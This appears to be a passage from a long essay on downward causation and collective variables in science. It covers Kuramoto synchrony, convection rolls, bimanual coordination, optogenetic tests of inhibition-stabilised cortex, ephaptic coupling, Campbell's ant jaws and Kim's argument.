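These results hold for an infinite population whose members respond to each other without delay. Below the threshold, r stays around 0.1 in a group of 100 instead of falling to zero. A fixed phase lag in every oscillator's response raises the threshold to 2Δ divided by the cosine of the lag (*Model Reduction for the Kuramoto-Sakaguchi Model*, 2020), so a lag of 60 degrees doubles it.

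Ott and Antonsen also showed that r can have an equation of its own. For Lorentzian frequencies and a certain class of starting states,

dr/dt = (K/2 − Δ)r − (K/2)r³

This equation has the same form as the reduced equation for u, with a term that makes r grow above the threshold and a cubic term that limits that growth. Someone who knows r, K and Δ can predict how r changes without knowing the individual phases. *Bayesian estimation of coupling strength and heterogeneity in a coupled oscillator model* (2025) uses the equation to estimate K and Δ from macroscopic measurements. For a frequency distribution whose tails fall off faster, Ott and Antonsen needed two coupled equations, and r alone was no longer enough.

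### What the arrows in the circle mean

In the rewritten model, neither direction of causation between the oscillators and r has the same meaning as the corresponding direction between u and s. Haken would say that the oscillators produce r, and that r, which appears in every oscillator's equation, acts back on them.

The upward arrow, from the phases to r, represents a definition. The phases determine r at the same instant, with no process in between, just as the firing rates of a hundred neurons determine their average.

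The downward arrow is an abbreviation for the influence of the other oscillators. *Hydrodynamic synchronization of flagellar oscillators* (2015) describes replacing the coupling between individual oscillators with a coupling to a mean field, an average over the population. Putting the sum back in place of Kr sin(ψ − θᵢ) gives the same equation and the same motion, so r contributes nothing beyond what the other oscillators contribute. Unlike s, which one can change while holding u fixed, r cannot change while all the phases are held fixed. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 means moving oscillators, and many different movements would produce that increase.

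The model contains a causal loop. Each oscillator influences the others, and their later phases influence it in return. Near the threshold, this can be accurately summarised as a larger r letting more oscillators lock, which makes r larger still, although the influences themselves are between oscillators.

Haken's picture captures the important fact that the other oscillators affect a given oscillator only through r and ψ. Two populations with the same r and ψ exert the same pull, even if they differ in almost every phase. This depends on every oscillator responding equally to all the others through a single sine, and isn't true of averages in general. If each oscillator responded only to its nearest neighbours, we could infer little about the pull on any one of them from the r of the whole population.

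Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, treats an order parameter as a form of compression, as when the magnetisation of a fridge magnet stands in for about 10²³ electron spins. On this view, a good order parameter keeps everything that matters for the prediction at hand, while a bad one may miss the pattern altogether. Schweitzer and colleagues simulated producers that influence each other through their average output, and found several synchronised groups, each with its own cycle. Because synchrony was high within the groups but low across them, measuring it only by the overall r would have missed most of the order. They write that the agents jointly create the order parameter and are in turn affected by it. Yet the average in their equations, like r, is a sum over the agents.

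An average can become a cause when something physical carries it. Haken mentions people who fall into step as they cross an elastic bridge. The deck's sway reflects their combined steps, but an engineer can clamp the deck or shake it with a machine to see whether the walkers change pace. In the concert hall, the carrier is sound, which takes about 0.06 seconds to travel 20 metres. "The rhythm" can mean the average timing of the claps, which the claps constitute, or the sound in the air, which they cause. Haken's circle is causal in both directions only if "the rhythm" means the sound.

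A difference in time scales justifies a simpler description of a system, but it does not show what acts on what. *Self-organization of brain function* says that such a difference leads to circular causality, since neurons act within milliseconds while a percept takes from half a second to a few seconds to form. However, an average can change slowly simply because it is an average. The number of people in a railway station may be steady for an hour while individuals come and go every second, but this does not mean that the number controls the passengers.

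*Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) raises a different objection, that Haken introduces his macroscopic variables artificially, so it isn't clear whether they follow from the microscopic description or even count as properties of the system. This criticism doesn't apply to Kuramoto's r, which anyone can calculate from a list of phases. It is stronger for an audience's "excitement", which Haken gives no way to calculate.

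### Convection cells

Convection gives u and s a physical meaning. A thin layer of fluid heated gently from below conducts the heat and stays still. Once the temperature difference between bottom and top exceeds a critical value, the fluid starts to circulate in rolls or hexagonal cells about as wide as the layer is deep. For water 5 millimetres deep between two plates at room temperature, the critical difference is about one degree. Heat-flow measurements reveal when circulation starts, because moving fluid carries more heat than still fluid.

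The meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced the equations of convection to three variables in 1963. In a very viscous fluid, two of these become nearly equal, which leaves, after rescaling, the pair of equations for u and s. The size of u gives the speed of the rolls and its sign gives the direction in which they turn, which is why there are two resting states. The variable s measures how far the circulation has mixed warm and cold fluid, and λ measures how far the heating exceeds the threshold. Faster rolls mix the fluid more, and mixing weakens the buoyancy that drives the rolls. Because u and s both describe the whole layer, this too is a loop at one level and doesn't connect a roll with the drops of fluid inside it.

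In *Downward Causation in Fluid Convection* (2008), the philosopher Robert Bishop proposes convection as a more concrete and less speculative case of downward causation than the usual examples from the philosophy of mind. He argues that the small parcels of fluid and the laws that govern them are necessary for what happens but not sufficient, because the large-scale convection cell constrains how each parcel can move. A parcel can drift in any direction in still fluid, but inside a cell it rises, crosses the top, sinks and returns.

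Friedrich Busse and John Whitehead (1971) shone a lamp through a grid of slits onto a layer of viscous fluid to start convection rolls of whatever width they chose, and then removed the grid. Rolls of moderate width persisted, while rolls that were much too wide or too narrow gave way to other patterns. The same fluid, between the same plates and with the same heating, can therefore sustain different patterns, and the path of a parcel of fluid depends on which pattern is present.

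Still, the lamp warmed the fluid in stripes; it didn't act on a pattern separate from the fluid. After that, each parcel moved under its own buoyancy and under pressure and friction from the fluid next to it. The layer keeps its rolls for much the same reason that the tanh loop keeps its state. The equations allow several lasting states, and the system's history determines which one it settles into. Bishop is right that the laws for a parcel don't determine its path without facts about the rest of the layer, but those can be facts about other parcels.

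The plates and the heater also shape the pattern, and this causal claim is easy to defend. McKenzie (2025) gives a similar example when discussing downward causation in *Emergence*. Slowly pushing in the piston of an insulated cylinder raises the average energy of the gas molecules inside. The molecules gain energy by bouncing off the advancing wall, which isn't part of the gas, although this can look like a whole acting on its parts because the volume belongs to the gas as a whole. Moving the plates apart likewise widens the convection rolls, with the container acting on its contents. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a question about wholes in general that also applies here, which is whether the convection cell itself is a further cause of the motions that compose it.

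### Two fingers

The best-known application of synergetics to behaviour involves a system with only two parts, a person's index fingers. In experiments published in 1981 and 1984, the neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to move these fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, while the pace gradually increased. At around two cycles a second, people switched without meaning to into a symmetric movement, with their fingers coming together and moving apart. People who started with the symmetric movement kept it at every speed, and those who had switched did not switch back when the pace slowed.

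Kelso recorded the position of each finger and calculated the relative phase ϕ, which is 0 for symmetric movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement. Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz (1985) took ϕ as the order parameter and the pace as the control parameter, and proposed the equation

dϕ/dt = −a sin ϕ − 2b sin 2ϕ

in which the ratio b/a falls as the pace rises. Near 180 degrees, a small deviation grows or shrinks at the rate a − 4b. Set a to 1. If b is also 1, the rate is −3 and deviations vanish quickly. At b = 0.3 the rate is −0.2, so they take 15 times as long to shrink. At b = 0.2 the rate is positive, and the slightest deviation carries the fingers away from parallel movement. Symmetric movement is stable for all these values, which explains why nobody switched back.

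The equation was designed to reproduce the switch, so its success in doing so is only weak evidence for it. But it also implies that parallel movement should recover more slowly from disturbances as the switch approaches, and therefore that random variation in ϕ should grow. Kelso, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner tested both predictions in 1986 and 1987. Fluctuations in relative phase grew shortly before the switch. When the researchers briefly pushed one finger during parallel movement, the fingers took longer to return to their previous relative phase at paces closer to the one at which the switch occurred.

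Haken took such findings as evidence that the brain does not control the fingers by running a stored motor program. They do count against a program that fixes each finger's timing in advance, since that would not explain the slow recovery. But a controller that continually corrects each finger in response to the other could produce all of these results, and one could reasonably call that a program too.

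The relative phase ϕ is the difference between the phases of the two fingers. The push changed ϕ immediately because it moved a finger, and the return to the old relation took time because signals had to pass through the nervous system. As with the oscillators, the causal loop runs from finger to finger.

Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey (1990) found the same kind of switch in pairs of people who sat side by side, each swinging a lower leg and watching the other's. The two people's nervous systems have no direct connection, so the coupling had to be visual. Covering both cases with one equation is a success for synergetics, which aimed to find laws that hold for very different materials. But the equation for ϕ doesn't show how the coupling works. An experimenter can interrupt the coupling between two people by asking them to look away, while finding where to interrupt it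 between two fingers requires looking inside the nervous system.

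## What stimulating and silencing neurons shows about loops in the brain

Neuroscientists can now interrupt activity inside a nervous system with great precision. In optogenetics, a technique from 2005, they give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein. Depending on the protein, light then makes those neurons fire or keeps them quiet. Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, explain that researchers usually call a group of neurons sufficient for a behaviour if switching it on reliably produces the behaviour, and necessary if switching it off impedes the behaviour. The researchers then infer that the same neurons cause the behaviour in ordinary life.

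This works well for a chain. In a loop, stimulated neurons also change the input they receive from other neurons. Light usually adds to a neuron's input and leaves the feedback intact, so the experimenter measures the combined effect of the stimulation and the feedback. For example, in a model network in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (2025), rhythmic stimulation of some neurons could fail to produce a rhythm in the network because the other neurons compensated.

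### How exciting neurons can lower their activity

The cortex contains excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. Let E and I be the average activity of the two populations in a patch of cortex, and suppose that it settles where

E = 2E − 2I + 10

I = 2E − I + g

The term 2E in the first equation represents the excitatory cells exciting each other, 10 is a constant input from elsewhere, and g is the extra input that light gives the inhibitory cells. Without light, E and I are both 10. Raising g to 1 lowers E to 9 and I to 9.5, so exciting the inhibitory cells in this model reduces their activity.

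When the light comes on, the total input to the inhibitory cells rises from 10 to 11, so they fire faster at first. This slows the excitatory cells, which then excite each other less and slow down further. By the time the network settles, the inhibitory cells have gained 1 from the light and 0.5 from inhibiting each other less, but lost 2 from the excitatory cells. Their total input is now 9.5, so they fire more slowly than before the light came on. Misha Tsodyks and colleagues predicted this result in 1997, and neuroscientists call it the paradoxical effect.

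It disappears if the self-excitation is 0.5 instead of 2. E and I then rest at 4, and raising g to 1 moves them to 3.6 and 4.1. More generally, if the self-excitation is w, each unit of g changes I by (1 − w)/(2(3 − w)), which is negative when w is between 1 and 3. (Above 3 the network has no stable resting state.)

The threshold is 1 because above it the excitatory cells cannot stay steady by themselves. With w = 2 and I held at 10, nudging E up to 11 raises its input to 22 − 20 + 10 = 12, which raises E again. The network settles only because I rises along with E, so neuroscientists call it inhibition-stabilised. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a simulated brain easily has a seizure if nothing counters its excitatory loops. Inhibition also has to be quick enough. With these numbers, the network settles only if the inhibitory cells take less than twice as long as the excitatory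 ones to respond to a change in input.

Holding I at 11 would be a different experiment. The first equation would then have an unstable solution at E = 12, but E would start at 10 and fall until the excitatory cells went silent.

The model also predicts that I will rise again in brighter light. As g rises from 0 to 10, E falls from 10 to 0 and I falls from 10 to 5. Firing rates can't be negative, so beyond that point the inhibitory cells lose no more excitation, and I rises, reaching 7 when g is 14. The turning point should therefore come just as the excitatory cells stop firing.

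### Tests in the cortex

Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, looked for these effects in awake mice whose inhibitory neurons all carried a light-sensitive protein. They shone blue light on the visual cortex while the mice faced a blank grey screen, and recorded 167 neurons in the upper layers. The light slowed the firing of 146 (87%). This is weak evidence for the effect, because about 80% of cortical neurons are excitatory and should slow down whether or not the effect exists. The researchers had to identify the inhibitory neurons, and they couldn't do this by picking the ones that sped up.

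To cut the loop, the researchers applied drugs that block excitatory and inhibitory synapses, so that neurons responded to the light but hardly at all to each other. Fifty-six neurons then fired faster in the light, which identified them as inhibitory. Before the drugs, weak light had slowed the firing of 91% of these neurons.

The details also fit the model. The inhibitory neurons fired faster at first, peaking 7 milliseconds after the light came on, but by 13 milliseconds they were firing more slowly than before the flash. The initial increase was only 0.03 extra spikes per neuron per flash, so an experimenter could easily miss it. As the light got brighter, the inhibitory neurons' firing rate began to rise again at about the brightness that nearly silenced the excitatory neurons.

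Sanzeni and colleagues fitted a two-population model to the recordings to estimate the self-excitation that corresponds to w. The median estimate was 4.7 and the most probable value was 2.5, both well above 1. The other connections in their model differ from those in the example, so values of self-excitation above 3 can be stable. They also estimated that inhibition responded 4.4 times more slowly than excitation. The network would become unstable if that ratio reached 5.3.

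A rival explanation is that one type of inhibitory neuron slows another, which doesn't require strong excitation. Sanzeni and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the same neurons slow down in weak light and speed up in bright light. Such a network could be tuned to reproduce the turning point, but the two-population model predicts it without special tuning.

The effect also appeared in somatosensory and motor cortex, though it was weaker in motor cortex. It persisted under light anaesthesia, which reduced the firing of excitatory neurons from 6.4 to 3.5 spikes a second. An influential model of the visual cortex predicts that the network stops needing inhibition for stability when its activity is low enough. If the model is right, this change must happen at activity levels below those of a resting or lightly anaesthetised mouse.

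### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Several earlier experiments had stimulated inhibitory neurons without finding the effect. One likely reason is that they stimulated too few. If light reaches only a fraction f of the inhibitory cells in the example, then for each unit of g, the cells it reaches gain 1 from the light and 0.5f from reduced inhibition, and lose 2f of excitation. Their activity therefore changes by 1 − 1.5f. If the light reaches all the inhibitory cells, the change is −0.5, as before. If it reaches 60%, the change is +0.1, although the connections are the same.

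Sanzeni and colleagues saw a similar difference among parvalbumin (PV) neurons, the most numerous class of inhibitory neuron. When they used a virus to deliver the light-sensitive protein, weak light slowed only 22 of the 42 PV neurons they identified. In mice bred to carry the protein in most or all PV neurons, weak light slowed 24 of 27. They counted cells and found that about half as many neurons had the protein with the virus as with breeding.

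Stimulating a single class also makes the result harder to interpret. *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* (2020) warns that box-and-arrow diagrams are of limited use for reasoning about such networks, and Sanzeni and colleagues agree that a paradoxical response in one class doesn't prove that the excitatory neurons need inhibition for stability. *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* (2025) suggests measuring the total inhibitory current reaching the excitatory neurons instead.

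The absence of a paradoxical response isn't conclusive either. Wu, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing*, fitted models with four cell types to recordings from mouse visual cortex. Their best ten models all needed somatostatin neurons, another inhibitory class, for stability when the animal saw a large stimulus. Yet in some of these models, stimulating all the somatostatin neurons equally raised their average activity. The paradoxical effect appeared when Wu and colleagues stimulated the neurons in a particular spatial pattern, with stronger stimulation at the centre of the visual stimulus than around it. Experimenters have yet to test this model prediction.

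Vafaei, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Laminar-specific control of response gain and orientation-tuning by parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory interneurons*, used light to activate PV neurons in the visual cortex of marmosets and found that 278 of 310 neurons responded less to visual stimuli. They assumed that the neurons that fired faster in response to the light were the PV neurons. These made up about 8% of the total, close to the expected share, so few may have been misclassified. But this method could not identify a paradoxical response in PV neurons, because any that slowed down would have been classified as another type.

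Stimulation can still reveal the connections in a loop if researchers stimulate every population in turn and record all of them. In the example, adding 1 to the input of E raises both E and I by 1, while adding 1 to the input of I lowers E by 1 and I by 0.5. Only one set of connection strengths produces all four responses, but any one response could mislead. (If R is the matrix of responses, the matrix of connections is 1 − R⁻¹, where 1 is the identity matrix.) Potter and Mitchell discuss a 2023 atlas of the nematode worm's nervous system, made by stimulating neurons and recording how activity spread to others. Its entries are likewise responses of the whole network, so a strong response need not mean a strong direct connection.

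### Recovery after silencing

When researchers silence neurons instead, a loop can hide what those neurons contribute. Nuo Li, Kayvon Daie, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann (2016) trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait, and then lick left or right to report it. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. The researchers used light to silence this area in one hemisphere for part of the wait. After they switched off the light, the neurons quickly returned to the firing pattern for the coming lick, and the mice still mostly chose correctly.

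When Li and his co-authors silenced both hemispheres, the difference between left and right trials did not return. After silencing on one side, then, the intact hemisphere had evidently restored the plan in the other. Each hemisphere could still maintain its planning activity alone after the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two. The connection is therefore not needed to hold a plan, but it is important for restoring one after a disturbance. Someone who silenced only one side and measured only licking might have concluded that the area played no part in planning.

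Other experiments fit this pattern but don't establish its cause. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* (2017), silencing either of two motor areas affected mice less than silencing both. The areas may be redundant, with each already doing enough for the task, or one may change its activity to compensate when the other is silenced. Recording from one area while silencing the other could distinguish these possibilities. Compensation also makes it harder to interpret the effects of removing parts from artificial neural networks.

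*A cortico-collicular pathway for motor planning in a memory-dependent perceptual decision task* (2021) reports that disrupting a pathway from the motor cortex to the superior colliculus on one side biased animals' choices towards one direction. Disrupting it on both sides made their choices depend less on the evidence when they had to remember it. The one-sided experiment alone would have suggested that the pathway affects only which way an animal moves.

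It is also hard to silence only one region. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, point out that the effects of a local manipulation spread because neurons connect to others nearby and far away. A change in behaviour after silencing may therefore come partly from regions that the light did not reach.

### Silencing part of a population

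The superior colliculus experiment by Lee, Rohrer and Sparks raises a different problem, because the monkeys could look at the silenced neurons' preferred location without any recovery. The drug affected a small patch of tissue, although Hölken's main text says it affected single neurons. The experiment was designed to compare two ways neurons might jointly specify an eye movement. *Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus* (2019) gives equations for both. One is the weighted average from the earlier example. In the other, every spike adds a small fixed movement in the neuron's preferred direction, and the eye moves by the sum.

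In that example, five neurons preferring 8 to 12 degrees respond to a target at 10 degrees with strengths 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. If each unit of activity adds a ninth of the preferred movement, both rules give 10 degrees. Silencing one neuron then separates them:

| Neuron silenced | Movement under averaging | Movement under summation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 8 degrees | 10.25 | 9.11 |
| 10 degrees | 10 | 6.67 |
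| 12 degrees | 9.75 | 8.67 |

Under summation, the eye always falls short. The monkeys' eyes moved as averaging predicts.

Averaging can't fully explain the results, though. Alizadeh and Van Opstal (2022), in *A spiking neural network model of the Superior Colliculus that is robust*, note that eye movements hardly change over a wide range of strong collicular activity but become smaller and slower when the input is weak. Halving every neuron's activity would leave an average of 10 degrees unchanged but reduce a sum of 10 degrees to 5. The stable movements during strong activity therefore count against simple summation, while the smaller movements with weak input count against simple averaging.

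### Whether a mechanism can contain loops

Hölken draws a much broader conclusion from the colliculus. He argues that if this population were a mechanism, a few well-aimed interventions on its vital components should make it fail. They do not, so he thinks mechanistic explanation is usually the wrong approach to complex natural systems, although he allows that it suits general questions such as how neurons produce spikes.

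A mechanism need not have a vital component. The averaging rule specifies what each neuron contributes, which explains why silencing the neuron tuned to 10 degrees doesn't change a movement of 10 degrees. This explanation is mechanistic because it divides the population into parts and describes how their contributions combine, even though no single neuron represents the target.

A mechanism can also include feedback. *Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus* models an electrode that directly activates a few neurons, which recruit a large population through their connections with one another. The resulting eye movement is nearly the same over a range of currents because most of the population's activity comes from these connections. The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defended such explanations in 2010 under the name "dynamic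 mechanistic explanation". Their main example was the body's daily clock, in which genes produce proteins that later suppress those same genes.

Hölken also argues that mechanistic explanations cannot specify the conditions under which a system switches from one pattern of behaviour to another. Sanzeni and colleagues' model is a counterexample. It consists of a population of excitatory neurons, a population of inhibitory neurons and their connections, and it predicts that the inhibitory neurons' firing rates will stop falling and start rising at the point where the excitatory neurons fall silent.

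Hölken is right that studying each component separately isn't enough. Inhibitory neurons with blocked synapses fire faster when stimulated with light, but nobody could predict the paradoxical effect from that fact alone. Predicting it requires solving the equations for both populations together. Learning can also change the connections, so an accurate wiring diagram may become outdated. An explanation of the brain therefore has to include its dynamics and how its structure changes. Hölken would probably regard this as a concession, and to that extent the dispute is about how broadly to use the word "mechanism".

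In his positive proposal, he describes a system as moving through a landscape of possible states, with valleys that attract nearby states and hills that repel them, and he thinks this "causal topology" is a cause in its own right. In the tanh loop, the two stable states would be valleys. Both valleys follow from the equations for x and y, and an experimenter can reshape the landscape only by changing a connection or an input. The landscape usefully summarizes where the system would go from each starting point, but the silencing experiments give no reason to count it as a further cause.

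### Electric fields that neurons produce together

The electric field around neurons is a better candidate for a collective influence. Active neurons drive currents through the surrounding fluid, and the currents of many neurons add up to a field that electrodes can detect. The field slightly changes the voltage across each neuron's membrane, which can affect when the neuron fires. Neuroscientists call this influence, which doesn't require synapses, ephaptic coupling.

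Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick (2010) found weak electric fields, of about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre, in the cortex of living ferrets. They then applied fields to slices of ferret cortex that were producing a slow rhythm, and even a field of about 0.5 millivolts per millimetre could synchronize the rhythm with the field. In another experiment, they measured the slice's activity and used it to control the applied field in real time. Fields that reinforced the activity strengthened the rhythm, while opposing fields weakened it.

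Costas Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) studied how electric fields affect single neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage across the membrane of a neuron's cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts. This is too little to make a resting neuron fire, which typically takes a rise of 10 to 20 millivolts. But the fields could affect the timing of spikes in neurons that were already firing, especially if they fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. A single synapse can have an effect of similar size, but a field reaches all the nearby neurons at once.

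Chia-Chu Chiang, Dominique Durand and colleagues (2019) found that slow waves of activity could travel through slices of mouse hippocampus at about 0.1 metres a second without synaptic transmission. The waves crossed a complete cut in the tissue when the two sides were close together, and applying a local electric field about as strong as the natural one could block them. These experiments show that neurons can influence each other through electric fields, but it is harder to tell how much the fields matter in an intact brain, where synapses are also active.

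An experimenter can use an electrode to strengthen or cancel a field before any neuron has responded, but can't change an average firing rate without changing the firing of individual neurons. The same neural currents can also produce different fields. In fluid with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a current of one nanoampere spreading from a point raises the voltage 50 micrometres away by about 5 microvolts. If the conductivity is halved, the same current raises the voltage twice as much. The currents cause the field under a physical law that includes other factors, whereas firing rates determine their average by definition.

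The field follows the neurons' currents almost instantly, much as an average follows the numbers that make it up, so timing doesn't separate the two cases. The field still passes the intervention test, because an experimenter can set the field and see whether the neurons respond, or change the neurons' currents and see whether the field changes.

Ephaptic coupling is a causal loop between neurons and the electric field they produce. The field isn't made of neurons, just as the light in Haken's laser isn't made of atoms, so calling this loop an action of the whole brain on its parts would require a further argument.

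In *Vortices in brain activity*, Freeman (2009) calculated an order parameter from electrical recordings of the cortical surface and wrote that it imposes order on neural activity. The feedback he describes, though, runs between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The recordings measure the activity of those neurons, and the order parameter summarises the recordings. Evidence that an electric field can affect neurons doesn't show that a number calculated from the field is a cause.

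### Voltage and ion channels

Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, describes a loop between levels inside a single neuron. The neuron's membrane contains ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through when open. The voltage across the membrane affects whether these channels open, and the current through them changes the voltage. When a neuron fires, the voltage rises enough to open sodium channels, which let in positive charge, raising the voltage further and opening more channels. Other channels then bring the voltage back down. Pessoa says neither the channels nor the voltage has priority, and he deliberately sets aside whether the voltage's influence counts as downward causation.

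Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out this process in 1952 by breaking the loop. They used an electronic circuit to hold the voltage of a squid's nerve fibre at chosen values and measured the resulting currents. In their equations, the channels determine how fast the voltage changes, not its value at that moment, because charge takes time to build up on the membrane. Two cells whose channels are in the same state can therefore have different voltages.

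The voltage does not supervene on the channels, and an experimenter can set it independently of them. Pessoa can fairly say that the loop connects two levels, because the voltage belongs to the cell and each channel is a molecule. But the channels do not make up the voltage the way neurons' firing rates make up their average. The loop is as clearly causal as the one between neurons and their field, and for the same reason it leaves open whether a whole can act on the parts that constitute it.

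### Wider accounts of what causes behaviour

Potter and Mitchell accept the results of stimulation experiments but object to the picture that often accompanies them, in which each neuron drives the next like a falling domino. They argue that this picture leaves out too much because it replaces mental processes with neural ones, isolates a few neurons from the rest of the brain, and covers only present activity, not the animal's history.

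They begin their alternative by distinguishing producing causes from dependence causes. When a ball breaks a window, the ball is the producing cause because it supplies the force. The strength of the glass is a dependence cause, because stronger glass would not have broken. People seldom mention the glass because its strength is ordinary and fixed. A neuron's response also depends on conditions such as the strength of its synapses and its current voltage, but these change constantly. Tse calls them the neuron's criteria for firing.

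Synaptic strengths already count as causes under the intervention test, since changing them changes how a neuron responds. Potter and Mitchell are therefore criticizing what neuroscientists choose to look for, not the interventionist idea of a cause. Their criticism is fair, because the same light slows the inhibitory cells in the network of E and I or speeds them up depending on the self-excitation, and knowing only which cells the light activates would not explain the difference.

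Potter and Mitchell also use the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, while the structuring cause is the electrician's earlier wiring, which is why pressing the button rings the bell. Suppose two mice hear the same tone, but one has learned to expect food after it and the other a shock. The tone triggers approach in the first mouse and freezing in the second, and their training explains the difference.

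A complete description of each mouse's present brain might predict its response without mentioning the training, because the training now acts through the changes it left behind. But that description would not explain how the mice came to differ. The example also clarifies Potter and Mitchell's most ambitious claim, that neural activity has some of its effects because of what it means to the animal. If the tone's meaning is what the animal has learned to expect after it, then meaning clearly affects behaviour. It is less clear that meaning has any effect beyond that of the synapses and activity that embody it.

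Pessoa is more concerned with the form of models. The simplest network models consist of a fixed list of nodes and the links between them, and he wants links that change over time, nodes with their own dynamics, and several levels in one model. Differential equations can already do much of this, as Hodgkin and Huxley's show. He also argues that organisms keep acquiring new possible states, so nobody can list all the relevant variables in advance. Here he draws on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the new things that existing things make possible.

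Pessoa doubts that conventional mathematics can capture this open-endedness. The experiments on inhibition did not need to capture it, because a model with two populations was enough to predict how neurons respond over less than a second, while their wiring hardly changes. His objection is stronger for learning and development, where connections change and the variables that matter at the end may not have mattered at the start.

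## Downward causation and Kim's argument against it

The loops between neurons and their electric field, or between ion channels and voltage, don't show whether a whole can act on the parts that make it up. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "downward causation" in a 1974 paper on hierarchically organised biological systems. His example comes from evolution and is much less mysterious than many of the ideas now called downward causation.

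### Campbell's ants

The example is the jaw of a worker ant or termite, which is a lever. If a muscle pulls with force F at a distance a from the hinge, the tip, at a distance b, bites with force Fa/b. Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, retell Campbell's point that real jaws come close to the best design for biting hard. To explain how one ant grows such a jaw, a biologist starts with its DNA, which specifies the proteins that form the muscle and shell. But explaining why ants carry this DNA rather than another sequence requires the law of the lever.

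Suppose one version of a gene attaches the muscle 1.2 millimetres from the hinge instead of 1 millimetre, which makes the bite 20% stronger, and colonies with this version leave 10% more daughter colonies. Workers don't reproduce, so selection depends on the success of the colony. If 1% of colonies have the version at first and pass it on unchanged, about 54% have it after 50 generations and 99% after 100. The proteins in ant jaws have changed because of how levers work. Campbell's general principle was that where selection acts on organisms, the laws that apply to organisms partly determine the distribution of the molecules inside them.

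Campbell then gave an example from a higher level, the colony. Some soldier ants have jaws so specialised for fighting that workers have to feed the soldiers, and explaining the proteins in those jaws requires facts about the colony's division of labour.

All of this is consistent with the laws of chemistry. Campbell considered himself a reductionist, and he described selection as editing what direct physical causation produces. He also pointed out that the causation is downward only if one treats many generations as a single moment. When the generations are considered separately, DNA affects jaws, jaws affect how well a colony feeds itself, and feeding affects which DNA reaches the next generation. As with the thermostat, the variables form a causal loop, although the events at particular times form a chain. Martínez and Moya agree that any single step shows only upward causation, and that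 the downward influence appears in the sequence of steps.

The whole doesn't change its own parts in this example either. An ant's strong jaw affects how many later ants have the same DNA as that ant, but it doesn't alter the ant's own DNA.

Philosophers of biology disagree about how much selection explains even in this case. Elliott Sober compares selection to a rule that admits only children who read at third-grade level to a classroom. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not how any particular child learned to. He argues that selection likewise explains how common a trait is, while inheritance and development explain why an individual has it.

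Martínez and Moya reply, following Karen Neander, that selection also affects which variants arise. Suppose gene version G3 is one mutation away from G2 and two away from G1, and each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance. In a population of a million G1 carriers, both mutations will occur together about once every million generations. If selection has already spread G2 to the whole population, G3 arises about once a generation. Sober could accept all this and still say that mutation and inheritance, not selection, gave a particular ant its genes. But Campbell's claim requires only that the success of organisms affects which genes exist later, which is clearly true either way.

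### Three readings of the term

Later writers applied Campbell's term to wholes acting on their own parts, with no generations in between. They have meant at least three different things by it.

On the same-instant reading, a whole changes its parts at the same moment that they make it up. Kim defined this claim exactly in 1999. A whole W consists of parts a₁ to aₙ. Each part aᵢ has a property Pᵢ, the parts stand in some relation to one another, and together these facts give W a property M. The claim is that W's having M at time t causes one of the parts, aⱼ, to have Pⱼ at t. For example, M could be a crowd's panic and aⱼ a woman in the crowd who is running. Her running is among the facts that make the crowd panicked, so the panic would have to exist already to cause something it depends on, which Kim thought absurd.

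Circularity alone does not make downward causation absurd, since the simultaneous equations of a feedback loop are circular too. But an experimenter can hold one variable in such a loop fixed and watch the other respond, whereas nobody can hold a panic fixed and wait for the running that makes it up to respond.

The delayed reading avoids the circle. W's having M at noon causes aⱼ to have some new property a little later, as when the panic at noon makes a man start running a minute afterwards. Kim saw nothing strange in some such cases, such as when someone walks from the study to the kitchen and her heart and lungs are therefore in the kitchen ten minutes later.

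Haddad, in *Demystifying Downward Causation in Biology*, discusses a more interesting candidate, the proportion of soldiers to workers in colonies of *Pheidole* ants. Adult soldiers inhibit larvae from developing into soldiers, so a colony with too many soldiers raises fewer of them, and the proportion moves back towards its usual value. The proportion is a property of the colony, the larvae are members of the colony, and the effect comes later. A sceptic will answer that particular soldiers affected particular larvae, and would make the same kind of objection to Hölken's wolves.

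Haddad points out that biologists also speak of downward causation when the cause isn't made of the affected parts. For example, a change in the food supply can affect which caste a larva joins. Haddad calls this weak composition, because the environment contains the ants but isn't made of them. These are cases of ordinary causation between separate things and need no special defence.

On the constraint reading, a whole limits what its parts can do. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero developed this idea in *Dynamics in Action* (1999). In her sense, a constraint changes how likely events are by making them depend on one another, without exerting any force. For example, the letter u makes up about 3% of English text but is almost certain after a q. Juarrero thinks that parts first become interdependent, and that the whole they form then narrows what each part can do. Bishop's claim that a convection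 cell restricts the path of each parcel of fluid also fits this reading.

In *Downward Causation*, Hodgson summarises a classification by Claus Emmeche, Simo Køppe and Frederik Stjernfelt (2000). They call constraint "medium" downward causation and consider it viable, but they reject a "strong" form, in which a whole changes the laws that its parts obey.

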